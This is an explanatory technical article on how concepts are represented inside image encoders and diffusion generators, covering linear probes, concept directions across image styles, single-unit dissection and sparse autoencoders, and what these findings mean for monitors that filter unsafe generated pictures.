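# Internal concepts in image models and their use in safety monitoring

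## How image models work and where a monitor can look

Image models are neural networks that take in or produce pictures. Some turn a picture into a list of numbers that other software can search or label, and others produce a new picture from a sentence. In both kinds, the input passes through many layers, and the numbers a layer computes for a given input are its *activations*. Some activations appear to track *concepts*, which are properties that people can name, such as nudity, blood or a particular cartoon character.

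Companies that run image generators have to keep some pictures from their users, often by running a classifier on the finished picture. A monitor that reads the generator's internal values could act sooner and might also make fewer mistakes. Finding a concept in those values does not by itself show that such a monitor would work better.

### Vision encoders

A vision encoder turns an image into a vector, which is a fixed-length list of numbers. Many current encoders first cut the image into square patches and give each patch its own vector. Each layer updates these vectors using information from the other patches, and the network then outputs one vector for the whole image.

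CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from pictures with captions. Training pulled the vector of each picture toward the vector of its own caption and away from the vectors of other pictures' captions, so the vector of a dog photograph lies close to that of the words "a photo of a dog". DINO, from Meta, learned from pictures without captions, by giving similar vectors to different crops of the same picture. Neither training method specified where the network should represent concepts such as blood or nudity. Any orderly arrangement of these concepts would be a by-product of training, so researchers have to measure whether one exists.

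Some generators and filters also use encoders. Early versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used family of open image generators, process prompts with CLIP's text encoder. The built-in safety checker also uses CLIP, as Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *InGuard*, their paper on a safety system from Alibaba.

### From a prompt to a picture

A diffusion model learns to predict the random noise added to real pictures. Training adjusts the model to reduce its prediction error. To make a new picture, the trained model starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at each of many steps.

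Doing this on pixels takes a lot of computation. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, moved the work to a compressed array, the *latent*. They first trained an encoder that compresses pictures and a decoder that restores them, then trained the diffusion model on the compressed version. According to *Generative Models* (2026), a review of the field, the latent in the first Stable Diffusion models has four channels, each an eighth of the picture's height and width. A 512-by-512-pixel picture holds 786,432 numbers, and its latent holds 16,384, which is 48 times fewer. Nearly all the large image generators that the review describes now work on latents.

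*Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (Liu, Zhang and Long, 2026) divides a run of Stable Diffusion into four stages. A text encoder turns the prompt into a series of vectors, one for each word or piece of a word. The program then samples a random latent. A denoising network removes some noise from that latent in each of several steps, typically 50. Finally, a decoder turns the denoised latent into pixels in a single pass.

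The prompt enters the denoising network through *cross-attention*, for which Rombach and colleagues give the formula

softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V.

Each position in the latent supplies a query (a row of Q), and each piece of the prompt supplies a key (a row of K) and a value (a row of V). The dot product of a query and a key, divided by the square root of d (the number of entries in each vector), gives a score for how well the position and the word match. The softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to one, and the position receives the weighted sum of the values. The weights for one word across all positions therefore form a rough map of the picture. When Liu and colleagues plotted the map for "car", the high weights fell where the car would appear, even at early steps.

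In older models, the denoiser is a U-Net, which shrinks the latent in stages and then enlarges it. Newer models mostly use transformers, the architecture behind language models. Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, put text and image vectors into one sequence so that information flows both ways and the text vectors change as the image forms. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a current model of this type that uses a complete vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, as its text encoder. A finding about the activations of a U-Net from 2022 may not hold for such a system.

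One more ingredient makes the picture follow the prompt closely. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, dropped the caption at random during training, so that one network learned to predict noise both with a prompt and without. At each step of generation the network then makes both predictions, and the program exaggerates the difference:

ε_guided = ε(no prompt) + γ · [ε(prompt) − ε(no prompt)].

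Suppose that for one number in the latent the prediction is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it. At a guidance scale γ of 7.5, the guided value is 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.1 = 0.95. A scale of 1 applies no guidance and gives 0.3, the prediction with the prompt. Ho and Salimans write the same rule as (1 + w)ε(prompt) − wε(no prompt), so their w is γ − 1, and comparing settings across papers requires checking which form each one uses. Because guidance uses both predictions, each step gives a monitor two sets of activations, one with the prompt and one without.

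Some generators work differently. OpenAI (2025) described the image generator in GPT-4o as autoregressive, meaning it produces a picture piece by piece, much as a language model produces text. An autoregressive model also has activations, but it has no noisy latent that becomes clearer step by step. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* (2026) that the company declined to name the method used in ChatGPT Images 2.0.

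### The one-step clean estimate

Many recent models use *flow matching*, a variant of diffusion that joins noise and picture by a straight line. Let x₀ be pure noise, x₁ the finished latent, and t a time that runs from 0 to 1. The mixture at time t is

xₜ = t·x₁ + (1 − t)·x₀.

Along this line the latent moves at a constant velocity v = x₁ − x₀, and the network learns to predict v. Adding the velocity times the remaining time gives

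xₜ + (1 − t)v = t·x₁ + (1 − t)·x₀ + (1 − t)·x₁ − (1 − t)·x₀ = x₁.

The noise cancels, leaving the finished latent. For example, if the latent is a single number, with x₀ = −1, x₁ = 2 and t = 0.25, the mixture is 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × (−1) = −0.25 and the velocity is 2 − (−1) = 3. Adding 0.75 times the velocity to the mixture gives −0.25 + 0.75 × 3 = 2, which is x₁.

In practice the network has only xₜ to work from, and many pairs of noise and picture produce the same xₜ. The equations in *Semantics Lead the Way* (2025) show that its best prediction is the average velocity over all of these pairs. The value −0.25 could also have come from x₀ = 0 and x₁ = −1, with a velocity of −1. If both pairs are equally likely, the average velocity is 1 and the estimate is −0.25 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.5, halfway between the two possible pictures, 2 and −1. This averaging is why early estimates look blurred. At t =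 0 the mixture is pure noise and contains no information about the final picture, so a perfectly trained network's estimate is an average that depends only on the prompt. In theory, a monitor that reads the estimate at the first step therefore gets no information beyond what is in the prompt.

The blur can clear quickly. Wang and colleagues decoded the estimates from one nine-step run and found a recognisable scene by the third or fourth step, while the latent was still visibly noisy. The estimate takes almost no extra computation because it reuses a velocity the denoiser has already computed, but running a classifier on it requires more.

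Models that predict noise instead of velocity also allow this estimate. For a latent z = αx + σε, it is (z − σε)/α, which Ho and Salimans use in their sampling procedure. Esser and colleagues reverse the direction of time, with the picture at t = 0, so in their notation the estimate is z − t·v.

### Where a monitor can look

| Place | When it is available | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Before generation | Blind to the random starting noise |
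| Text embedding | Before the first denoising step | Blind to the random starting noise |
| Activations | During each step | Specific to one model; content may still be unsettled |
| Latent or clean estimate | At each step | Blurred or noisy early on |
| Finished image | After decoding | The full cost of generation is already spent |

A prompt filter takes little compute, but the prompt alone does not determine the picture. Liu and colleagues point out that some offensive prompts give safe pictures, and that harmless-looking ones can give unsafe pictures from certain random seeds, the numbers that determine the starting noise. A check on the text cannot distinguish between seeds. The same limit applies to checks on the text embedding, the set of vectors that the text encoder passes to the denoiser. However, because a large encoder has already processed the prompt, a small classifier on the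 embedding may be enough.

The seed affects the image once denoising starts. In one example, Liu and colleagues used a prompt about a girl covered in blood for the first step and a prompt about a dog on grass for every later step. The finished picture still contained blood. This suggests that the first steps fix much of the content, although we can't tell from a single example how often this happens.

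Deployed services can monitor several places. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* safety document lists classifiers for the request text, user-uploaded pictures, and the finished image.

Monitors that work during generation are of two kinds, which papers often describe in the same words. *Activation reading* takes numbers from inside the denoising network and tests whether they represent a concept. Liu and colleagues do this with activations from just before the U-Net's last cross-attention layer. *Preview reading* treats the latent or the clean estimate as an early, rough picture and classifies it. *FLOWGUARD* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) turns the latent into a small image with a linear formula that takes little compute, then passes that image to an ordinary image classifier. Wang and colleagues skip the conversion and train an image classifier directly on the estimated latent, which is still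 preview reading because the latent is a compressed picture.

A successful preview reader shows that the picture becomes recognisable early. It doesn't show whether the generator has anything like a concept of nudity, just as a classifier that recognises nudity in a photograph reveals nothing about the camera. A successful activation reader gives some evidence of such a concept, but the evidence weakens as the reader grows more complex, because a large trained network may derive the concept from simpler information in the activations.

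### Four claims

Research on internal concepts tends to run four claims together:

1. The concept can be decoded from the activations.
2. It has a simple form: one direction in activation space, or one unit.
3. The model uses it to make the image.
4. A monitor does better by reading it.

The standard evidence that a model's activations contain information about a concept is a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of activations that researchers fit on labelled examples and test on new ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives the formula ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the vector of activations, W and b are the fitted weights, and g turns the sum into a prediction. High accuracy means that the information is present. In an image generator, accuracy should also be higher than the same test achieves on the prompt alone. Otherwise, the probe may have found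 little more than a word from the prompt.

Saying that a model represents a concept in a simple form, such as a single direction or a single unit, is a stronger claim and needs a comparison. A probe that reads a single direction should do about as well as a more flexible probe, and should keep working when the objects and backgrounds change. A single unit should do about as well as the whole layer. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) argues that such a claim has a definite meaning only for a stated model, layer, concept and set of inputs. The choice of concept made a large difference in one of its examples, a network trained on the board game Othello. Linear probes for black and white pieces reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99%. Some concepts don't fit a single direction at all, such as the days of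 the week, which some language models arrange in a circle.

To show that a model uses a concept, researchers have to change the activation and watch the output. A probe cannot show this, because a layer may carry information that later layers ignore. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of work on language models, reports mixed results. In one experiment, removing a property that probes read with high accuracy did not necessarily hurt the model much. In another, using a probe to adjust activations improved the model's grammar on test sentences. To run the equivalent experiment on an image generator, researchers keep the prompt and seed fixed, change the activation, and check that the concept changes in the picture while little else does.

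Testing the fourth claim requires comparing the internal monitor with an output classifier on the same images and labels, with similar training data and the same rate of false alarms. Few comparisons meet these conditions. Wang and colleagues state that they compared complete safety systems, not classifiers at matched thresholds, so the result cannot be attributed to any one part.

None of the first three claims implies the fourth. A leftover trace that the generator ignores can still help a monitor detect harm reliably, while a concept that the generator does use may give a monitor no information beyond what the finished picture shows. One reason not to expect a large gain in accuracy is that the decoder computes the picture from the final latent, so a good enough classifier can find any harm visible in the picture. An internal monitor could still do better where the output classifier is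 weak or the picture is ambiguous, such as a blue robot cat that may or may not be a protected character. It could also save compute by stopping a bad run halfway.

### Scoring a monitor

Suppose a monitor gives each of 1,000 pictures a high, middle or low score for harm:

| Score | Harmful pictures | Harmless pictures |
|---|---|---|
| High | 80 | 45 |
| Middle | 15 | 135 |
| Low | 5 | 720 |
| Total | 100 | 900 |

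If the operator blocks only high scores, the *true-positive rate* is 80/100 = 80% and the *false-positive rate* is 45/900 = 5%. Blocking middle scores as well raises these rates to 95% and 20%. Every monitor has this tradeoff, so a true-positive rate means little without the matching false-positive rate.

*AUROC* summarizes a monitor's performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful picture scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. Here it is about 0.93, compared with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. A monitor with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at the very low false-positive rates that a busy service needs.

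*F1* is calculated at a single threshold. It combines the true-positive rate with precision, the share of flagged pictures that really are harmful, and equals 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of harmful pictures the monitor flags, FP the number of harmless ones it flags, and FN the number of harmful ones it misses. Blocking high scores gives an F1 of 160/(160 + 45 + 20) = 0.71. Unlike the other measures, F1 depends on the share of pictures that are harmful. The same monitor at the same threshold would score 0.86 on a test set in which half the pictures are harmful, and 0.25 on traffic with ten harmful pictures for every 900 harmless ones.

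Papers on whole systems may use still other measures. Wang and colleagues, for example, report a "safety rate", which is the share of all requests that end without an unsafe picture. The five generators they tested already scored between 44% and 57% with no safeguard.

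## Measuring whether vision encoders represent concepts as directions

The *linear representation hypothesis* is the claim that a network represents each concept as a direction in activation space. The idea goes back to word vectors, where subtracting the vector for "queen" from the vector for "king" gave nearly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man". Lee and colleagues point out that such findings depend heavily on the test. One well-known set of word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in one collection and fewer than 30% in a larger one.

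In text, the word "three" links three fingers to three spheres, but a photograph of a hand showing three fingers and a handwritten 3 share almost no pixels. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, tested whether encoders still use the same direction for both. They call each kind of image, such as digits or hands, a *regime*.

### Three versions of the hypothesis

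Let φ(x) be the vector that an encoder computes for image x, and let x and x′ be two images that differ in one concept only, such as the same kitchen clean and dirty. Sonthalia and colleagues separate three properties that people call linear:

- *Linear separability*: some weights w and threshold b exist such that w·φ(x) > b when the concept is present and not otherwise.
- *Shared direction*: one vector v exists such that φ(x′) − φ(x) = αv for every such pair. The number α may differ between pairs.
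- *Additive composition*: φ(x′) − φ(x) = v for every pair, so the change has the same length everywhere as well as the same direction.

A linear probe tests only separability. A toy example with two-number vectors shows why that falls short of a shared direction:

| | Without blood | With blood | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Drawing | (1, −1) | (1, 1) | (0, 2) |

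The two coordinates add up to 2 when there is blood and to 0 when there isn't, so a probe that sums them and uses a threshold of 1 classifies all four images correctly, even though the two difference vectors are at right angles. A probe fitted on the photographs alone would use only the first coordinate, which is 1 for both drawings, so it would give both drawings the same score.

If the drawing with blood moves to (4, −1), its difference becomes (3, 0). The differences now have the same direction but different lengths, so additive composition fails. If the drawing moves to (3, −1) instead, the lengths also match and additive composition holds.

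A threshold may not transfer even when the direction is shared. Suppose the drawings lie at (5, −1) and (7, −1). The difference is again (2, 0), but the photograph probe, with its threshold of 1, flags both drawings. For the probe to work on drawings, its threshold must be reset using the midpoint between the two classes of drawings.

Real activations are noisy, so alignment is a matter of degree. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, worked out what partial alignment does to a probe. In their setting, a probe learns to distinguish squares from circles on red shapes and then has to classify blue ones. If c is the cosine between the square-to-circle directions for the two colours, d the distance between the average blue square and the average blue circle, and σ the spread of the blue scores along the probe, then

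error rate ≈ Φ(−c·d/2σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula assumes roughly normal scores and a threshold already reset to the blue midpoint. With d = 4σ, the error rate is about 2% when the directions coincide (c = 1), 16% at c = 0.5, 34% at c = 0.2, and 50%, which is guessing, at c = 0.

### Making the hypothesis testable

The strong form of the hypothesis is that networks represent all their features as directions. Some language models arrange the weekdays in a circle, which is enough to refute it. The weak form is only that networks represent some features as directions. Lee and colleagues object that no result can count against the weak form, because a defender can reply that any feature that fails the test is not one of those represented as directions.

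Their remedy is to choose a measure of error and a tolerance in advance, as well as the model, layer, concept and inputs. The claim is then that some linear map from that layer predicts the concept with an average error below the tolerance.

This makes the hypothesis falsifiable, but it still only requires the concept to be separable. The toy example meets this condition when the data include both photographs and drawings. To show that a direction is shared, researchers have to measure it in one regime, such as photographs, and check it in another, such as drawings.

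### Concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced the *concept activation vector* in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. A user collects pictures of a concept, such as stripes, and a set of random pictures, then trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart from one layer's activations. The vector perpendicular to the classifier's decision boundary is the concept's direction, v. Some of their experiments needed only 30 pictures from a search engine.

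Their method, TCAV, then measures how much the network's output responds to that direction, v. If h is the output score for a class such as "zebra", the sensitivity at one image is ∇h·v, the rate at which h rises as the activations move along v. The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which this rate is positive. The results included links between red and fire engines and between stripes and zebras.

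Any two sets of pictures give a vector, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore refitted each concept's vector, typically 500 times, against different random pictures, and kept the concept only if its scores differed consistently from 0.5. This test guards against meaningless vectors, but it doesn't show that a vector represents the concept it is named after. When the researchers sorted pictures of stripes by a "CEO" vector, the top three were pinstripes, probably because the CEO photographs contained suits. The test also doesn't show that stripes on a zebra and stripes on a shirt share a direction.

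### Forty-six encoders and ten concepts

Sonthalia and colleagues tested this on 46 encoders, including CLIP, DINO, networks trained to fill in hidden patches, and *supervised* networks, which learn from category labels. The regimes for counting were handwritten digits, raised fingers, dots and rendered spheres. Those for cleanliness included carpets, kitchens, pools and rooms.

The ideal test needs pairs of images that differ only in the concept, but real collections don't contain them. A handwritten two and a handwritten three, for example, also differ in slant and stroke width. The researchers approximated such pairs within each regime. To pair twos with threes, for instance, they chose the one-to-one matching with the smallest total distance between the encoder's vectors. Each pair gives a difference vector Δ.

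The *direction-consistency score* measures how well these differences line up. Within a regime, each difference is compared with the average of all the others:

DC = (1/n) Σₖ cos(Δₖ, average of the other Δs).

To compare two regimes, we replace the leave-one-out average with the average difference from one regime and compute its cosines with the differences from the other regime. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no agreement.

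The random baseline replaces the differences under test with differences between random images from the pooled data for that concept. A direction counts as detectable if its score beats this baseline at a significance level of 0.05/m², where m is the number of regimes. The *fragmentation score* is the share of cross-regime comparisons that fail. Four regimes give 12 comparisons, because digits to spheres and spheres to digits count separately.

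| Change | Detectable within a regime | Detectable across regimes |
|---|---|---|
| Dog to horse | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Young to old | 100.0% | 94.6% |
| Foggy to sunny | 99.6% | 85.5% |
| Ancient to modern | 100.0% | 81.7% |
| Bright to dark | 99.5% | 77.2% |
| Ripe to unripe | 100.0% | 68.5% |
| Clean to dirty | 99.5% | 51.8% |
| Two to three | 100.0% | 46.9% |
| Cooked to raw | 97.8% | 44.7% |
| Dry to wet | 97.8% | 18.3% |
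| All tests | 99.1% | 52.2% |

They call this pattern, in which a concept has a consistent direction within each regime but not across regimes, *fragmented linearity*. Their explanation is that some concepts keep the same visual cues across regimes while others do not. A horse has the same shape in a photograph and a sketch, and wrinkles indicate age on both faces and hands, but three fingers and a written 3 share no such cue.

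The within-regime column is weaker evidence than it appears. Among handwritten digits, going from two to three changes the shape of a pen stroke, so any encoder that can tell the digits apart is likely to show a consistent difference, which need not have anything to do with number. The rows are also not strictly comparable. The counting tests used 100 images per value in each regime, while those for wetness, cleanliness and similar attributes used 30, which makes a weak shared direction easier to miss.

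### Supervised models, CLIP and SigLIP

How an encoder was trained makes a large difference. In a supervised vision transformer, the direction from two to three scored 0.45 to 0.59 within regimes. Across regimes, 8 of the 12 comparisons did not beat the baseline, giving a fragmentation score of 0.67, and the other four scored only 0.03 to 0.05. In CLIP, all 12 beat the baseline. For the direction from clean to dirty, 11 of 12 comparisons failed to beat it in the supervised model, and one failed in CLIP. DINOv3 fell between the two on counting, with half of its comparisons beating the baseline, none of which involved handwritten digits.

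Captions may be part of the cause, since they use the same word for a dirty carpet and a dirty pool, but they can't be the whole cause. MAE, an encoder trained without captions to fill in hidden image patches, had a kitchen direction for dirtiness that scored 0.57 on rooms, against 0.25 for CLIP. However, MAE passed only two of 12 comparisons on counting.

A model can also pass the test and still be far from representing a concept as a single direction. CLIP's scores for two to three ranged from 0.08 to 0.29 across regimes, compared with 0.51 to 0.74 within them. SigLIP, which was also trained on captioned images, scored higher, with 0.17 to 0.54 across regimes and 0.65 to 0.86 within them.

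Part of the shortfall comes from noise in individual pairs, which lowers the within-regime scores too. Dividing a cross-regime score by the target regime's own score removes much of that noise and gives a rough cosine between the two average directions. The result is about 0.24 (0.17/0.72) for CLIP's digits and spheres and 0.70 (0.54/0.77) for SigLIP's dots and spheres. If the classes were as far apart as in the earlier example (d = 4σ), the formula from Yang and colleagues would give error rates of about 32% and 8%, so only SigLIP's would make a usable probe, even though both regime pairs count equally as "detectable".

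Encoders with more consistent directions within regimes also tended to have more consistent directions across regimes. For every concept, the rank correlation was between 0.38 and 0.89 (Kendall's τ, where 1 means the same ordering and 0 means no relation). Sonthalia and colleagues do not claim that one causes the other.

The researchers also tested the directions as probes, estimating a direction in one regime and using it to classify images from another. Encoders with better cross-regime alignment gave more accurate probes. The rank correlations between alignment and accuracy were 0.77 for two to three, 0.66 for clean to dirty and 0.53 for foggy to sunny. The researchers set the threshold using five images of each class from the new regime, so the result shows that a direction can transfer but doesn't show that a finished classifier can.

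### Is a direction the right shape?

All these tests assume that if a concept has a simple form, that form is a direction. Several recent studies of DINO models question this assumption.

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, start from the mathematical fact that linear probes can be accurate on an untrained network if it has enough random features. They rendered 10,000 simple scenes with four people and two animals, then more scenes with the same kind of layout in a second visual style. Linear probes on DINOv3 explained 88% of the variation in the figures' positions (R² = 0.88). Probes on the same architecture with random weights reached an R² of 0.33, or 0.66 when better tuned.

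The reverse prediction, from positions to activations, had an R² of 0.18 for DINOv3 and 0.02 for the random network. Training had added structure, but the positions accounted for less than a fifth of the variation in DINOv3's activations. Larger DINOv3 models scored higher in the forward direction but lower in reverse.

A monitor can read a concept that accounts for little of the variation in the activations, so a low reverse score is not in itself a problem. Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that a concept that lies faithfully along a curve would also score low. However, the rest of the activations may change the monitor's reading when the images change. In a related test, when probes trained on one visual style were applied to the other, their correlation with the true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65, even after the researchers had centred each style separately.

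*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes a more radical proposal, that concepts are regions rather than directions. The team first used a sparse autoencoder to decompose DINOv2's activations into 32,000 directions. These clustered more than the standard theory predicts, and some came in opposite pairs, such as white shirts and black shirts. The team suggested that each image patch's vector is a sum of several blends, each a weighted average of a few landmark vectors. A patch might be mostly "rabbit" among the animal landmarks and mostly "brown" among the colours. On this view, a concept is present when the vector is close to the concept's landmark, and moving the vector further in the same direction eventually takes it outside the region where real activations lie.

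Part of the argument comes from the architecture, since each attention head outputs a weighted average and the layer adds the outputs of its heads. But this is true of any attention layer, whether or not the landmarks match anything people can name. The measurements provide more specific evidence. Straight lines between two patch vectors quickly left the area that real vectors occupy, and ten landmarks per image were enough to reconstruct the patches as accurately as the sparse autoencoder. Fel and colleagues call this evidence preliminary because other geometries could produce the same results.

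A less drastic alternative gives each concept a few dimensions instead of one. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) decomposed DINOv3's activations into blocks of directions that switch on together. Blocks could use up to 16 dimensions but averaged between two and four. Blocks of about that size described the activations in fewer bits than single directions did. The clearest example comes from InceptionV1, an older image classifier in which separate neurons respond to curves at different angles. One block covered every angle, and its activations formed a closed loop as the curve turned. A single direction detects curves on one side of this loop and misses those on the other.

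*A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a similar result in models that control robots from camera images. Erasing the directions that carried distances above 15 cm made those distances unreadable but left shorter ones readable, and erasing the directions for shorter distances had the opposite effect. Distance looks like one concept to a person, but these models use at least two sets of directions for it. *Task-Induced Riemannian Metrics for Vision Transformer Feature Spaces* (2026) goes further and lets the measure of distance within the feature space vary from point to point.

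Linear methods can still handle concepts with a few dimensions, because a linear map can have several outputs. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (de Senneville, Bou and colleagues, 2026) built one map for all colours by linearising the part of a vision-language model that answers questions about a picture. Unlike separate probes for individual colours, this map can give answers for colours that were absent when it was built. On those colours, it was right 51% of the time, compared with 72% for the full model.

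### What this means for a monitor

A monitor that uses a direction learned from photographs may miss the same concept in drawings. This is an inference, because none of these studies fitted a direction for nudity or blood on photographs and tested it on drawings, and most examined encoders, not the inside of an image generator. The results for CLIP are the most relevant because Stable Diffusion's built-in safety checker uses CLIP.

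The dog-to-horse result is a reason not to overstate the risk, since the direction was detectable in 99.3% of tests across its four regimes (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches). Nudity depends largely on visible shape, so it may behave the same way. Violence is more doubtful because a picture can show it through a wound, a weapon or a posture, which makes it seem closer to "dirty" or "wet".

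*UnsafeBench* (2024), the closest direct test, evaluated whole classifiers. It took unsafe photographs that existing safety classifiers recognised and turned them into oil paintings with Stable Diffusion. Some classifiers trained only on real-world images did worse on AI-generated ones, partly because of artistic style. The test doesn't distinguish a change in the concept's direction from a shift in the classifier's threshold.

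How to repair the monitor depends on which of these has happened. A few labelled drawings may be enough to reset the threshold if only the midpoint has moved, but if the direction has changed, the probe has to be fitted again on drawings or on both kinds of image together. Yang and colleagues proved for two common types of network that the nonlinear function at the end of a layer weakens the alignment between contexts, and they found evidence of the same effect in DINOv3. A probe may therefore also transfer better if it reads the values just before that function.

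## Looking for concepts in single units and learned features

Concept activation vectors can only reveal concepts that someone has chosen to look for. The alternative is to examine the parts of a network one at a time to find out what each responds to. Early studies examined single units, while more recent ones examine features that a second network learns from the first network's activations.

### Single units

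A *unit* is one entry in a layer's activation vector. In a convolutional network, the kind that dominated vision before transformers, each unit has a value at every position, which gives a coarse map of the picture. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, named units by comparing these maps with pictures in which people had marked objects, parts, materials, textures and other properties, 1,197 concepts in all. For each unit they kept the positions with the highest 0.5% of activations across the whole data set. They then measured how well this region matched the region marked for each concept:

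IoU (intersection over union) = area in both regions / area in either region.

A unit counted as a detector for a concept if the IoU was above 0.04. If a unit's region covers 100 squares, lamps cover 60, and the two share 8, the IoU is 8/(100 + 60 − 8) = 0.053. The unit therefore counts as a lamp detector even though 92% of its region contains no lamp. The threshold is low partly because a unit's region covers so little of the data that even an ideal unit would have a low IoU with a concept that fills a large share of the pictures.

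Units in the early layers mostly detected colours and textures, while more units in the later layers detected objects and their parts. To check the automatic names for these units, Bau and colleagues showed people the image patches that most activated each unit in AlexNet, an early image classifier. Among units whose meaning people agreed on, raters accepted 71% of the automatic names and 91% of the human-written names in the last convolutional layer. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%.

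The researchers also tested whether single units match concepts more often than random directions do. They rotated the activation space of a 256-unit layer, so that each new unit was a random mixture of the old ones. The number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%, so concepts line up with single units more than they would by chance. But the rotation destroys no information, because later layers could reverse it. A linear probe would be just as accurate after the rotation as before.

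Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) extended the method to generative adversarial networks, the leading image generators before diffusion, in *GAN Dissection*. They again looked for units whose maps matched an object in the picture, such as a tree. According to the survey *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025), they then forced those units off and on and compared how much of the object appeared in the two pictures. This tests whether the generator uses the units.

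In 2021, researchers at OpenAI described *multimodal neurons* in CLIP, units that respond to one subject in several forms. The best-known one responded to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and the written word "spider". Such a unit is closer to an abstract concept than a texture detector is, but responding to text as well as images can cause errors. When the researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. A monitor that relied on such units could mistake a written word for the object it names.

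### Why one unit responds to unrelated things

Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, describes units as usually *polysemantic*, meaning that one unit is active for several seemingly unrelated concepts. The standard explanation is the *superposition hypothesis*, which holds that a network represents many more concepts than its layers have dimensions by giving the concepts overlapping directions. The overlap does little harm as long as only a few concepts are present at once. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, call this hypothesis the core assumption behind sparse autoencoders.

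For example, a layer with two units could represent three concepts:

| Concept | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 |
| Car | 0 | 1 |
| Blood | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Unit 1 is active for cats and blood, and unit 2 for cars and blood, so neither unit alone identifies blood. The direction (0.6, 0.8) identifies it better, because its dot product with the activations is 1 for blood, 0.6 for a cat and 0.8 for a car. But a picture of a cat beside a car has activations (1, 1), which give a dot product of 1.4, higher than for blood. Superposition makes reading a concept unreliable when other concepts appear together in unusual combinations.

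### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover such directions from the activations alone, with no labels. In the version that Tinaz and colleagues use, an encoder turns the activation vector h into a much longer list of feature values s, and a decoder rebuilds h from them:

s = TopK(ReLU(W_enc(h − b)))

ĥ = W_dec·s + b

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and together the columns form the *dictionary*. Training adjusts both matrices and the offset b to reduce the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖². Instead of TopK, older versions use a penalty, λ·Σ|sᵢ|, that pushes feature values toward zero. Many versions also include a term that reactivates *dead* features, which are almost never active.

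Suppose training has found the three directions in the table, the rows of W_enc equal those directions, b is zero and k is 1. For the activations (1.2, 1.6), the encoder computes 1.2 for cat, 1.6 for car and 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 1.6 = 2 for blood. It keeps only the largest value, which is blood's, and the decoder returns 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), exactly the original activations.

For the cat beside the car, the values are 1, 1 and 1.4. The encoder again keeps "blood", and the decoder returns (0.84, 1.12), a squared error of only 0.04. Keeping "cat" would have given (1, 0), with an error of 1. The loss therefore favours the one concept absent from the picture. A larger k would allow the correct answer, but the example shows why accurate reconstruction is weak evidence that the features represent the concepts they appear to represent.

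### Features in diffusion models

*One-Step is Enough* (Surkov, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) inside SDXL Turbo, a version of Stable Diffusion that needs only one to four denoising steps. Tinaz and colleagues studied an ordinary 50-step model. *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues, 2025) studied FLUX.1, a transformer with 12 billion parameters. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (Yeung, Poduval and colleagues, 2026) trained one dictionary on whole denoising runs.

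| Study | Generator | Where | Dictionary size | Active features | Source of names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surkov and colleagues | SDXL Turbo | Four U-Net blocks | 5,120 per block | 160 | Images with high activation |
| Tinaz and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Three U-Net blocks at three times | 5,120 per block and time | 10 or 20 | Overlap with detected objects |
| Shabalin and colleagues | FLUX.1 Schnell | Layer 18 | 64,000 | 64 | Descriptions by Gemini |
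| Yeung and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Middle U-Net block at six times | 3,840 | 50 on average for the whole run | None |

The three U-Net studies decompose the change that a block makes to its input separately at each position in the picture, so each feature has a map, just as a unit does. In SDXL Turbo, Surkov and colleagues found features for chains of lights, tuxedos, animal hair and tiger texture. One block appeared mainly to affect composition, another to add local details, and a third to control colour and style. The middle block's role was less clear. Several of its features responded to positions, such as the bottom right of a face, and changing them had little visible effect.

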